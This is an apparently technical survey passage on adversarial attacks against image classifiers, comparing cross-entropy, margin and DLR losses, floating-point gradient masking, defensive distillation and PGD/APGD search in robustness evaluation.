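### Why the margin and DLR losses suffer only search failure

Robey and colleagues' result about the maximum of the margin depends only on the sign of the loss, so it also holds for DLR. DLR has the same sign as the margin because its denominator is positive wherever the loss is defined. If the ball contains an adversarial example, the maximum of either loss is therefore positive, and the classifier errs wherever the loss is positive. The probability margin also has the same sign as the margin, so the result holds for it too.

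With three or more classes, no cross-entropy threshold separates correct from incorrect predictions, so the argument does not apply to cross-entropy, and Example A shows that its conclusion can be false. An attack on cross-entropy can suffer an objective failure or a search failure, whereas an attack on the margin or DLR loss can suffer only a search failure. Example B shows that a search failure can still make the margin or DLR attack the weaker one from a given starting point.

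How often the search fails depends on the classifier. To see how far their one-dimensional example generalises, Gowal and colleagues attacked a million random three-class linear classifiers with a single input value, using two random starts for each. Ordinary PGD found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. They found that with more classes, the attack also did worse as fewer wrong classes were reachable, and they regard having few reachable wrong classes as a sign of a good classifier.

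## When rounding removes the gradient: logit scale and floating-point error

The derivations so far assumed exact arithmetic. On a network with large logits, floating-point rounding can turn every entry of the cross-entropy gradient into zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if the ball contains many adversarial examples.

### Two limits of single precision

Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every prediction, and so every adversarial example, as it was, but moves the top class's probability towards 1 and the others towards 0. Croce and Hein write the cross-entropy gradient with a separate term for the true class:

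$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \nabla z_j$$

When the classifier is confident and correct, all these weights are close to zero, and a sign step works only if floating-point arithmetic doesn't round them to exactly zero.

Neural networks often run in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits. Numbers just below 1 are then about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so a probability that differs from 1 by much less than that becomes exactly 1. The smallest positive number the format can store is $2^{-149}$, about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, and anything much smaller becomes exactly 0, which is called underflow.

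Suppose a classifier gives the true class a logit of 3 and the other two classes logits of 1 and 0, and we multiply all three logits by 10 and then by 100.

| Logits | Gap to leading rival | $p_y - 1$, exact | $p_y - 1$, single precision | $p_r$, exact | $p_r$, single precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1, 0 | 2 | −0.156 | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| 30, 10, 0 | 20 | $-2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
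| 300, 100, 0 | 200 | $-1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | 0 | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | 0 |

In the last row every weight is zero, so the gradient is zero too. PGD steps along the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point and can succeed only through a lucky random start.

The middle row is less obvious and arguably worse. The true class's term has disappeared while the rival's remains. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the original true logit at a rate of 2, the leading rival's at a rate of 1 and the third not at all. The attacker should darken the pixel. With the logits multiplied by 10, the exact gradient for that pixel is about $-2.1 \times 10^{-8}$, but the computed one is $+2.1 \times 10^{-8}$, so the attack brightens it. (This assumes a program that obtains the true class's weight by subtracting 1 from $p_y$, as in the formula.)

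Double precision (64 bits) can still represent the weights in the last row. Multiplying the logits by another factor of ten gives $e^{-2000}$, which underflows even in double precision.

Researchers call such effects gradient masking: the model's gradients become useless to an attacker, but the adversarial examples are still there.

### Defensive distillation

The first well-known defence to fail in this way was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It works as follows:

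1. Train a first network, the teacher, with every logit divided by a temperature T before the softmax.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for each training image. An image of a 7 might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the plain labels, again dividing by T.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues reported that attack success on one network fell from about 95% to 0.5%, and that the gradients used to construct adversarial examples shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

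The last step of the recipe enlarges the logits. During training, the network compensates for dividing by T by learning logits about T times larger, and in use they are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt the defence with T = 100 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one, 83 times as much. Accuracy on clean digits hardly changed, from 99.4% to 99.1%.

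The attack that distillation had stopped is targeted and may change up to 112 pixels by any amount, so it does not use an L∞ ball. In each round it picks the pixels that most raise the target class and lower the others. In its original form it takes gradients of the logits, not of the probabilities, so a vanishing softmax gradient cannot explain why it failed. Carlini and Wagner instead attribute the failure to the attack treating all logit changes as equally important. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. Larger logits make this problem worse. However, the defence's inventors told Carlini and Wagner that their own attacks on distilled networks had used the softmax output, where the vanishing gradient applies directly.

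Carlini and Wagner switched to the gradient of the probabilities, found that it vanished, and divided the logits by T before the softmax to restore it. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the new rule amounts to picking the pixel that most raises the target's probability. The attack's success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with about 36 pixels changed on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though they call the comparison not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. They changed several things at once, so the increase from 0.45% does not measure the effect of rescaling alone, although the probability gradients would have been useless without it.

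A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the same two researchers replaced the loss instead. Their targeted margin uses the logits directly and needs no temperature, and they reported 100% success on both distilled and ordinary networks. This shows that the gradients of the logits were usable all along. However, these attacks minimise the size of the perturbation and have no fixed budget, so 100% success does not mean zero robust accuracy at a given ε.

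### Dividing one network's logits

Croce and Hein tested the effect of logit scale alone. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and co-authors on 1,000 test images, using 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy in the L∞ ball with ε = 0.031. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and, for each divisor, recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries equal to zero on correctly classified images.

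With the original logits, the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and PGD greatly overestimated the network's robustness. Rescaling alone restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate.

Another of their experiments shows the same pattern. On the full test set, PGD on cross-entropy left this network at 78.94% accuracy with each of three step sizes, with and without momentum, and so did APGD, which adjusts its own step size. Changing the step size has no effect if the attack does not move. Identical accuracy across step sizes is therefore a warning sign that is easy to check when evaluating a defence, as is a large number of zeros in the gradient.

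### A scale chosen at every step

A single divisor for the logits has to suit every image and every iteration. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu proposed recomputing the divisor for each image at each iteration. Let Δ be the gap between the two largest logits. The probability of the second-ranked class underflows once Δ exceeds about 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision or 744.44 in double precision. Each threshold is the negative natural logarithm of the smallest positive number in that format.

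Yu and Xu plotted the gap Δ for three CIFAR-10 networks. For the network of Atzmon and co-authors, the gaps run into the thousands. Dividing a gap of 10,000 by 10 leaves 1,000, which still underflows in single precision. Dividing it by 100 leaves 100, which barely avoids underflow, and dividing it by 1,000 leaves 10. The other two networks have gaps below 10, and one of them has gaps below 1, so underflow cannot weaken an attack on either. Cross-entropy attacks still overestimate the robustness of both.

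Yu and Xu attribute this to ordinary rounding, which makes the computed gradient slightly wrong even when nothing underflows. In a two-class calculation in half precision, they multiplied the logits so that the gap took a chosen value T. The relative error of the gradient was 100% above the underflow threshold, smallest near T = 1, and larger again as T approached zero. Attacks that held the gap at T in every iteration followed the same pattern, with the best results near T = 1. Their loss, called MIFPE (for minimising the impact of floating-point errors), is therefore

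$$\mathrm{MIFPE} = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad T \approx 1$$

The program treats Δ as a constant when it takes the gradient. A gap of 10,000 and a gap of 0.1 both become 1.

They compared losses under the same optimiser, with 100 iterations. On the network of Atzmon and co-authors, MIFPE lowered the measured robust accuracy by 39 points relative to cross-entropy, almost exactly as much as the margin loss did. On the other 18 CIFAR-10 networks in the L∞ ball, the gain over cross-entropy ranged from 0.86 to 7.58 points. All 19 results were within 0.6 points of the best known figures, which came from ensembles of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations. In the L2 ball, the gain was at most 1.14 points.

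### The theory of relative gradient errors

The choice T = 1 was empirical. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive a value. While an untargeted attack has not yet succeeded, the direction that matters is the margin's gradient, $\nabla z_r - \nabla z_y$. If the logits are multiplied by c = t/Δ, this direction enters the gradient with weight $c(1 - p_y^c)$, where $p_y^c$ is the true class's probability after the multiplication. The relative error is then at most

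$$\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{c\,(1 - p_y^c)\,\lVert \nabla z_r - \nabla z_y \rVert}$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest rounding error of the number format, $2^{-23}$ in single precision.

The best t maximizes $c(1 - p_y^c)$. Increasing t raises c but lowers $1 - p_y^c$, so the best value lies in between. With two classes the product is $t / (\Delta(1 + e^t))$, which is largest at t ≈ 1.28, close to the earlier choice of 1. For more than two classes, Yu and colleagues give a formula for t, but t also appears on its right-hand side, so it must be solved numerically. With many classes it can have more than one solution.

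They use a different rule when an untargeted attack has already succeeded or a targeted attack has not yet succeeded. In both cases the relevant weight keeps growing with t, and they raise t until just before the probability of the true class (for untargeted attacks) or the target class (for targeted attacks) underflows. Their experiments covered only untargeted attacks.

Recomputing t at every iteration improved on plain MIFPE by at most 0.19 points, or about 19 images in a test set of 10,000, and did slightly worse than plain MIFPE on the two ImageNet networks. Every run used the same random seed. Yu and colleagues write that their loss improves on GAMA-PGD, another 100-iteration attack, for every model, but their results show GAMA-PGD ahead on both ImageNet networks and on two of the three CIFAR-100 networks.

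### Is rounding really the cause?

When logits are in the thousands, the gradient is zero and dividing the logits restores it, which establishes rounding as the cause. Rounding is a much weaker explanation for the networks with small logit gaps.

Yu and Xu's own precision test counts against the idea that rounding errors hold the attack back. They attacked a network trained with TRADES, a common method for training robust classifiers, in half, single and double precision. The underflow threshold moved as expected, but otherwise the results followed the same pattern, and the robust accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed. They conclude that higher precision does not solve the problem. But going from half to double precision makes rounding errors about four trillion times smaller, so the attack should have become stronger if those errors were holding it back on this network.

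A related weakness of the 2025 bound is that it treats rounding error as a fixed amount, whatever the size of the number. That is about right for a subtraction such as $p_y - 1$, but otherwise floating-point numbers keep roughly the same relative accuracy at every size until they underflow or overflow, so multiplying a gradient by c does not in itself make it more accurate.

Rescaling also changes how cross-entropy divides its weight among the rival classes, an effect unrelated to rounding. In a ten-class example from Yu and colleagues, the true class has a logit of 3.8, the leading rival 3.6 and the next rival 2.5. Under plain cross-entropy, the leading rival has 62% of the rivals' total weight. MIFPE with T = 1 multiplies the logits by 5, which raises that share to 99.6%. Close to the decision boundary, MIFPE is therefore nearly a margin attack. When the gap between the true logit and the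 leading rival's is large, MIFPE shrinks the logits and spreads the weight over more classes.

This would also explain a pattern that Yu and Xu attribute to rounding. On images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded, the cross-entropy attack quickly brought the gap close to zero but stalled before the decision boundary, while MIFPE crossed it. The size of the gains fits this explanation too. Apart from the network of Atzmon and co-authors, the largest gain, 7.58 points, came on the network whose gaps are below 1, where plain cross-entropy spreads its weight most evenly.

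Yu and Xu also ran attacks in which only the n largest logits could influence the gradient, and found that the attack was stronger when n was larger. To remove the smaller logits, they scaled up all the logits until the unwanted probabilities underflowed. This changed the scale together with n, so the effect of n cannot be separated from the effect of scale in this experiment.

### What rescaling leaves in place

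Cross-entropy can have an objective failure only if the largest margin in the ball is positive but at most log(K − 1). If the attacker divides the logits by α, this upper limit becomes α log(K − 1) in the original units. For ten classes and α = 1,000, it rises from about 2.20 to about 2,197.

Rescaling the logits to fix underflow therefore widens the range in which objective failure can occur. When a network's original logit gaps are in the thousands, that range is very narrow for cross-entropy, but the gradient is zero. Dividing the logits by 1,000 restores the gradient, but in many more balls the highest-loss point may be classified correctly.

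A scale that adapts at every step can still send the attack in the wrong direction. In Example A from the previous section, where eight weak rival classes outweigh the one that can overtake the true class, the gap at the original input is exactly 1, so MIFPE with T = 1 leaves the logits unchanged there. The attack starts in the same wrong direction as plain cross-entropy and ends at d = −1, where the classifier is still correct. The scale from the 2025 theory, about 1.5 at the original input, does not reverse the step either. In Example B, where plain cross-entropy succeeds and the margin loss fails, MIFPE also succeeds.

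### Losses that bypass the softmax

The margin loss contains no exponentials, so its gradient does not vanish as confidence grows. In the three-class example above, multiplying the logits by 100 makes the gradient 100 times longer. Its sign would be lost only if a constant factor brought the gradient near the limits of the number format, around $10^{-45}$ or $10^{38}$ in single precision, whereas cross-entropy loses the sign at a logit gap of about 104. Unlike the DLR loss, the margin loss is not scale-invariant, which matters if the scale varies from input to input.

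Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, examined 19 CIFAR-10 networks and singled out four with unusual logits or gradients. All four looked much more robust under PGD on cross-entropy than under stronger attacks. Rounding may matter a good deal in one of them, by Mustafa and co-authors, which has very large logits. Two others have logits so close to zero that no prediction reaches a probability of 0.51.

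Schwinn and colleagues attacked one of these under-confident networks, by Jin and Rinard, using APGD with several losses. Their rescaled cross-entropy divides the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplies them by a tunable constant before the softmax.

| Loss | Robust accuracy of Jin and Rinard's network |
| --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Margin | 47.78% |
| DLR | 21.33% |
| Cross-entropy, rescaled | 18.29% |

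Schwinn and colleagues suggest that small logits weaken the attack because the loss changes so little between iterations. That may partly explain the result for cross-entropy, but the margin loss does almost as badly, and multiplying the logits by a constant factor does not change its sign step. The two losses that do well both cancel, as their formulas are written, any positive factor that multiplies all the logits, even one that depends on the input. The results are what one would expect if an attack on this network could raise the cross-entropy and margin losses by shrinking all the logits together, though Schwinn and colleagues did not test for that.

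The fourth network, by Ding and co-authors, suggests that high confidence may not explain why an attack is weak. Its average confidence is about 0.95, among the highest of the 19 networks. With two classes, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to a logit gap of about 3, far from any rounding limit. Cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy to 50.13%. The margin and DLR losses did slightly worse, at 51.07% and 51.29%, so removing the softmax from the loss did not make the network easier to attack.

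## Experiments that change only the loss

The small examples and the rounding analysis show that either cross-entropy or the margin loss can be the stronger choice, depending on the network. Researchers measure how much the choice matters in practice by changing only the loss while keeping the network, the allowed perturbations and the computing budget the same.

### Seven objectives for the smallest perturbation

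An early comparison of this kind is in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Carlini and Wagner did not fix a ball. For each image and target class, their attack looked for the smallest successful perturbation by minimising

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where f is one of seven objective functions and the constant c sets its weight relative to the distance. They tested every function on 1,000 random cases, with 20 rounds of binary search for c and 10,000 iterations of the Adam optimiser in each round. The table shows their MNIST results for random target classes, using a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid. The functions ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

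| Objective | What the attack minimises | Mean L2 distortion | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cross-entropy with a constant | 4.35 | 100% |
| 2 | Margin between probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| 3 | Softplus of the margin between probabilities | 3.47 | 44% |
| 4 | Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| 5 | Logarithm of the target's probability, sign reversed | 3.58 | 100% |
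| 6 | Margin between logits, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| 7 | Softplus of the margin between logits | 3.53 | 100% |

Objectives 2 and 6 apply the same formula, one to probabilities and the other to logits, so comparing them isolates the effect of the softmax. The attack always succeeded with logits but only 44% of the time with probabilities. Mean distortion was lower with probabilities (3.22 versus 3.47), but that average leaves out the 56% of attacks that failed, which were probably the harder cases.

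Carlini and Wagner report a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst objective functions, and they call cross-entropy the worst. But in their results cross-entropy succeeded every time, with 25% more distortion than the logit margin, while objectives 2 to 4 failed in about half the cases.

It is also unclear which function the cross-entropy entry refers to. The sign in the printed formula for objective 1 would push the image away from its target. The formula for objective 5 takes the logarithm of $2p_t - 2$, which is undefined because $2p_t - 2$ is never positive. If the intended expression was $2p_t$, objective 5 is cross-entropy minus a constant, yet it did nearly as well as the logit margin.

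They attribute the differences to the constant c. The attack moves away from the original image only if c times the gradient of f outweighs the distance term. If the gradient of f is tiny near the original image, c must be very large. As the image approaches the target class, the gradient grows by a factor of about a million, and the same c makes the distance term negligible, so the attack overshoots. For objective 4, the search found an average c of $10^6$.

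This account fits objective 4 well, because the gradient of a probability shrinks with the probability. Carlini and Wagner also apply it to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. In a targeted attack with that loss, the weights on the rival directions add up to $1 - p_t$, which is close to 1 at the start, so the gradient should not be tiny then.

The ranking of the seven functions does not carry over to PGD in an L∞ ball, because PGD has a fixed budget and no constant c, and its sign step does not depend on the length of the gradient.

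### Three losses on 43 networks

Croce and Hein ran the largest fixed-ball comparison, on 43 published networks trained for L∞ robustness. Of these, 31 classify CIFAR-10, nine MNIST, two CIFAR-100 and one ImageNet. For each network, they used the same ε with all three losses, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. With APGD as the optimiser, mean robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the margin loss and 48.53% for DLR.

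PGD with momentum and a fixed step of ε/4 gave mean robust accuracies of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Cross-entropy therefore remains the weakest loss without APGD, but DLR loses its small lead over the margin loss.

The results differ widely between networks, which the means do not show. The table gives APGD's results for nine of the networks, accurate to about a tenth of a point.

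| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and co-authors | 87.1% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| Rice and co-authors | 85.3% | 56.8% | 55.1% | 55.7% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.1% | 53.9% | 54.0% |
| Pang and co-authors, with adversarial training | 80.9% | 55.9% | 44.1% | 44.6% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.3% | 69.4% | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 92.8% | 67.8% | 63.8% | 36.6% |
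| Atzmon and co-authors | 81.3% | 78.9% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Pang and co-authors, without adversarial training | 93.5% | 85.6% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Taghanaki and co-authors (MNIST) | 98.9% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the 43 networks, accuracy is 5.5 points lower under DLR than under cross-entropy. Ten networks, on each of which DLR beats cross-entropy by more than four points, account for the entire difference. One of them, which Pang and co-authors trained without adversarial training, accounts for 2.0 of the 5.5 points. On the other 33, accuracy under cross-entropy is about 0.3 points lower than under DLR and about 0.2 points higher than under the margin loss. Grouping networks by their results exaggerates the contrast between the two groups, but it shows that the means do not describe a typical network.

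### Networks that resist only cross-entropy

On four networks in the table, the margin and DLR losses roughly agree, while cross-entropy leaves accuracy much higher. The test with divided logits showed that rounding causes this gap on the network of Atzmon et al. The margin loss also lowers accuracy on this network by about 4.5 points more than DLR does, but the experiment does not show why.

Pang and co-authors' network without adversarial training shows the largest gap. Its accuracy is 85.58% under the cross-entropy attack but below 1% under each of the other two losses. Pang and co-authors had replaced softmax cross-entropy as the training loss, so unusual logits are an obvious possible explanation, but Croce and Hein did not test it by rescaling this network's logits.

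The evidence on whether rounding stops this attack is mixed. Unlike the attack on the network of Atzmon and co-authors, this one must move on at least some images, because the accuracy left by its fixed-step versions varied with step size and momentum, from 85.67% to 86.23%. On the other images, rounding could still stop it, or cross-entropy could be leading it towards points that the network classifies correctly.

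Pang and co-authors also combined their training loss with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. This shrinks the gap between the cross-entropy and DLR attacks from 85 points to 11, still far larger than the gap on most adversarially trained networks.

Large logits do not always make the losses perform differently. Schwinn and colleagues found very large logits in the network of Mustafa and co-authors, yet APGD reduced its accuracy to similar levels with all three losses: 4.48% with cross-entropy, about 4.7% with the margin loss and 4.54% with DLR. With small fixed steps, all three attacks were much weaker, and cross-entropy was still the strongest.

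### Networks that also resist the margin loss

On Zhang and Xu's network, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowers measured accuracy by about 5 points, and replacing the margin loss with DLR lowers it by another 15. On Wang and Zhang's second network, the drops are about 4 and 27 points. Rounding in the softmax cannot explain why the margin loss does so much worse than DLR, because the margin loss does not use the softmax.

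As with Jin and Rinard's network, an attack may be raising the margin loss by shrinking all the logits together, which does not raise DLR. But DLR also depends on the third-largest logit, and a helpful effect of that logit could also explain the results. Dividing the margin by another measure of logit size that does not single out the third class would help to separate these explanations.

Croce and Hein suggest only that some of these defences probably make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods. Even DLR overestimates the robustness of these two networks. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Zhang and Xu's network to 36.45%, 13 points below the DLR result, and that of Wang and Zhang's network to 26.93%, 10 points below.

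DLR's overall lead over the margin loss comes from a few such cases. Without Zhang and Xu's network and Wang and Zhang's two networks, the margin loss would be ahead by about 0.4 points on average. Croce and Hein draw a similar conclusion from the worst cases. When each loss is judged by its best result across seven optimiser settings, the margin loss is up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. An evaluator who can run only one of these losses on an unfamiliar defence therefore has good reason to choose DLR, even though the margin loss is slightly stronger on most ordinary networks.

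### Networks on which cross-entropy is strongest

Attacks with cross-entropy lower accuracy more than attacks with the margin loss or DLR on at least 13 of the 43 networks. On the network of Mądry and co-authors, for example, accuracy falls to 44.56% with cross-entropy, about 45.6% with the margin loss and 46.03% with DLR. The difference between cross-entropy and DLR is 147 of the 10,000 test images.

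This result is surprising because Mądry and co-authors trained their network on adversarial examples from cross-entropy attacks, which might be expected to make it resist cross-entropy better than losses not used in training. The network of Rice and co-authors, also adversarially trained, does show the expected order, with cross-entropy about 1.7 points weaker than the margin loss. Adversarial training alone therefore does not determine which loss gives the stronger attack.

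Example B, in which the leading rival class can never overtake the true one, may explain the cases where cross-entropy does better. Croce and Hein do not report which classes the successful attacks ended in, so their results cannot confirm this.

Cross-entropy also did better than untargeted DLR on all nine entries in Croce and Hein's separate evaluation of randomised defences, whose predictions on the same image can vary between runs. It left accuracy 0.6 to 5.4 points lower. For three of the entries, the attacks averaged 20 gradients at each point to reduce the noise. The other six are not independent of one another, because they cover three versions of one defence at two values of ε, and Croce and Hein attacked one version without averaging and reused the adversarial examples on the other two.

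They attribute this result to the fact that maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the attack first succeeds. Against a randomised classifier, a point just past the decision boundary may be misclassified on one run and classified correctly on the next, so lowering that probability further makes the error more likely to recur.

### Small differences in the L2 ball

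Croce and Hein repeated the comparison on six networks trained for L2 robustness, with ε = 0.5 for the five CIFAR-10 networks and ε = 3 for the one ImageNet network. The strongest and weakest losses differ by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.8 points on ImageNet, where 0.8 points is eight images in a sample of 1,000. Cross-entropy is the strongest loss on four of the six networks.

The choice of networks may explain much of this agreement. The L2 group contains none of the defences with gaps of ten points or more in the L∞ ball, such as those of Pang, Atzmon, Zhang & Xu, and Wang & Zhang. If those defences' unusual logits caused the gaps, they might well show large gaps in an L2 ball too.

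Engstrom, Rice and Ding, each with co-authors, supplied separate CIFAR-10 networks for each norm, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives the difference between the strongest and weakest losses, first in percentage points and then as a share of the images that the strongest loss broke.

| Source of the networks | L∞, points | L2, points | L∞, share of broken images | L2, share of broken images |
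| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engstrom and co-authors | 1.13 | 0.60 | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Rice and co-authors | 1.69 | 0.42 | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Ding and co-authors | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The L2 differences are smaller in all three pairs, partly because the L2 attacks break fewer images (about 20% to 22% of the test set, against 30% to 36% for the L∞ attacks), which leaves fewer on which the losses could disagree. This accounts for most of the contrast for the networks of Engstrom and co-authors, but a clear difference remains for those of Rice and co-authors.

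The geometry of the balls might explain the rest. The L2 ball of radius 0.5 does not reach the corners of the L∞ ball, and over shorter distances the same wrong class may keep the highest logit among the wrong classes, which would make the losses more alike. But each pair contains two different networks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the norm from the effect of training. Separating them would require running all three losses in both balls on the same network.

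### The gap in 2026

Recent papers on robust training still often report a cross-entropy attack, a margin attack and AutoAttack side by side. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes distillation in which a small robust network learns from a large one and then helps to improve the larger network. Its PGD and margin attacks both use 20 steps of 2/255 in the L∞ ball with ε = 8/255, so they differ in little besides the loss.

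In the paper's main comparisons of training methods, the margin attack is stronger than PGD on every CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 network, by 1.0 to 4.7 percentage points. On a small CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, accuracy is 51.53% under PGD, 50.57% under the margin attack and 48.04% under AutoAttack. On a network trained with AdaAD+IGDM, an existing distillation method, the figures are 57.01%, 53.83% and 52.75%. The gap between PGD and the margin attack is more than three times as large on the second network, although neither network is a broken defence.

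Differences of this size can reverse a conclusion about training. In one experiment, Li and colleagues apply their method to a small network already trained with AdaAD, another distillation method. Robust accuracy falls by 0.49 points when measured with PGD, but rises by 0.27 with the margin attack and by 0.20 with AutoAttack.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger disagreement in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. They insert a module after the last block of ResNet-18, a common image network, that multiplies the internal activations by input-dependent factors between 0 and 1. An additional training term, the ranking loss, penalises the network if its cross-entropy on an adversarial example is higher with reduced activations than with amplified ones.

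The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. PGD runs for 100 steps and the margin attack for 30, so comparing the columns isolates the effect of the loss less well than in *CARD*. The changes down each column are more informative.

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | Margin attack, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training only | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| With the module | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |
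| With the module, switched off at test time | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| With the module, trained without the ranking loss | 49.03% | 49.61% | 45.41% |

The module adds 9.5 points of robust accuracy under PGD, 4.1 under the margin attack and 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching it off in the trained network lowers robust accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD, but by only 0.7 under the margin attack and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain measured with PGD therefore depends on scaling the activations at test time, which has little effect under the stronger attacks.

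The scaling alone does not produce this effect. With the module but without the ranking loss, PGD is again slightly stronger than the margin attack. The scaling formula also matters. When Gonçalves and colleagues replace its logarithms with a plain ratio, PGD's figure falls by 7.5 points and AutoAttack's by only 0.4.

Reducing the last activations should generally reduce the logits too, and when logits are small, cross-entropy spreads its weight over many rival classes. That would weaken PGD without protecting the network from attacks that target a single rival class. Gonçalves and colleagues do not test this explanation. They made the module differentiable to avoid gradient masking, but a usable gradient can still lead a cross-entropy attack in an unhelpful direction. Running the same 100-step attack with the logits multiplied by a constant would be an easy way to check.

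## Experiments that change only the optimiser

Even when the perturbation ball and the loss are fixed, an attack can miss adversarial examples because its search moves toward the wrong part of the ball or stops making progress. Replacing a well-tuned PGD with a better search lowers measured accuracy by less than one percentage point on most adversarially trained networks. However, using a larger step, more iterations and many more restarts lowered it by more than 60 points on one defence.

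### Step size and momentum

Suppose PGD starts at the original image in an L∞ ball and takes sign steps of ε/4. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, each coordinate of the perturbation can take only nine values, from −ε to ε. If the loss peaks where some coordinate equals 0.6ε, that coordinate jumps back and forth between 0.5ε and 0.75ε. With a smaller step, the attack gets closer to the peak, but it needs more steps to cross the ball and is more likely to settle on whichever peak is nearest.

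At the opposite extreme, a step of 2ε takes any coordinate between −ε and ε to the limit or beyond, and the projection returns it to ε or −ε. Every iteration therefore lands on a corner of the hypercube, and the signs of the gradient at the current point determine which corner.

Momentum adds part of the previous move to the current one. Croce and Hein use

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + 0.75\,(z - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\right)$$

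where z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach. Away from the edge of the ball, a coordinate that keeps moving in one direction covers the full step each time, while one that alternates between two directions settles at 60% of it. The effect on robust accuracy depends on the network. In their tests with a step of ε/4 and cross-entropy, momentum changed the result for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and co-authors from 44.83% to 44.81%, and for an MNIST network of Wong and co-authors from 87.40% to 86.30%.

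### Why a thousand iterations can prove little

Croce and Hein also ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four networks, with seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small step sizes, and those did not give better final results.

PGD can get stuck in a loop. Without momentum, the next point depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same moves forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested for such cycles on 12 robust networks, using a step of ε/4 and up to 1,000 iterations per image. Stopping at the first repeated point saved 42% to 96% of the iterations on ten of the networks and gave exactly the same robust accuracy. In a typical cycle, the attack alternates between two points on the boundary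 of the ball.

For the images that PGD broke, the median number of iterations needed was two or three on every network. Doldo and colleagues report results after both 500 and 1,000 iterations for the seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. The second 500 iterations lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 points, even on the two CIFAR-100 networks where cycles rarely formed.

A flat curve of accuracy against iterations shows that the search has settled, but it gives little information about the rest of the ball. The search can settle at a low local maximum of the attack loss as easily as at the highest one. Another starting point or step size may lead to a different maximum.

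### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein designed to remove the choice of step size, begins with large steps and shortens them when progress slows:

1. Take one ordinary PGD step of size 2ε from the starting point.
2. At each later iteration, compute a PGD step of the current size and combine it with the previous move, using the momentum formula above.
3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
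4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since then.
5. After halving, return to the point with the highest loss and continue from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iteration budget, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves its step size at every checkpoint, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/64 by iteration 93. With a larger budget, the loss rises more slowly at first because the attack explores for longer, but it ends higher.

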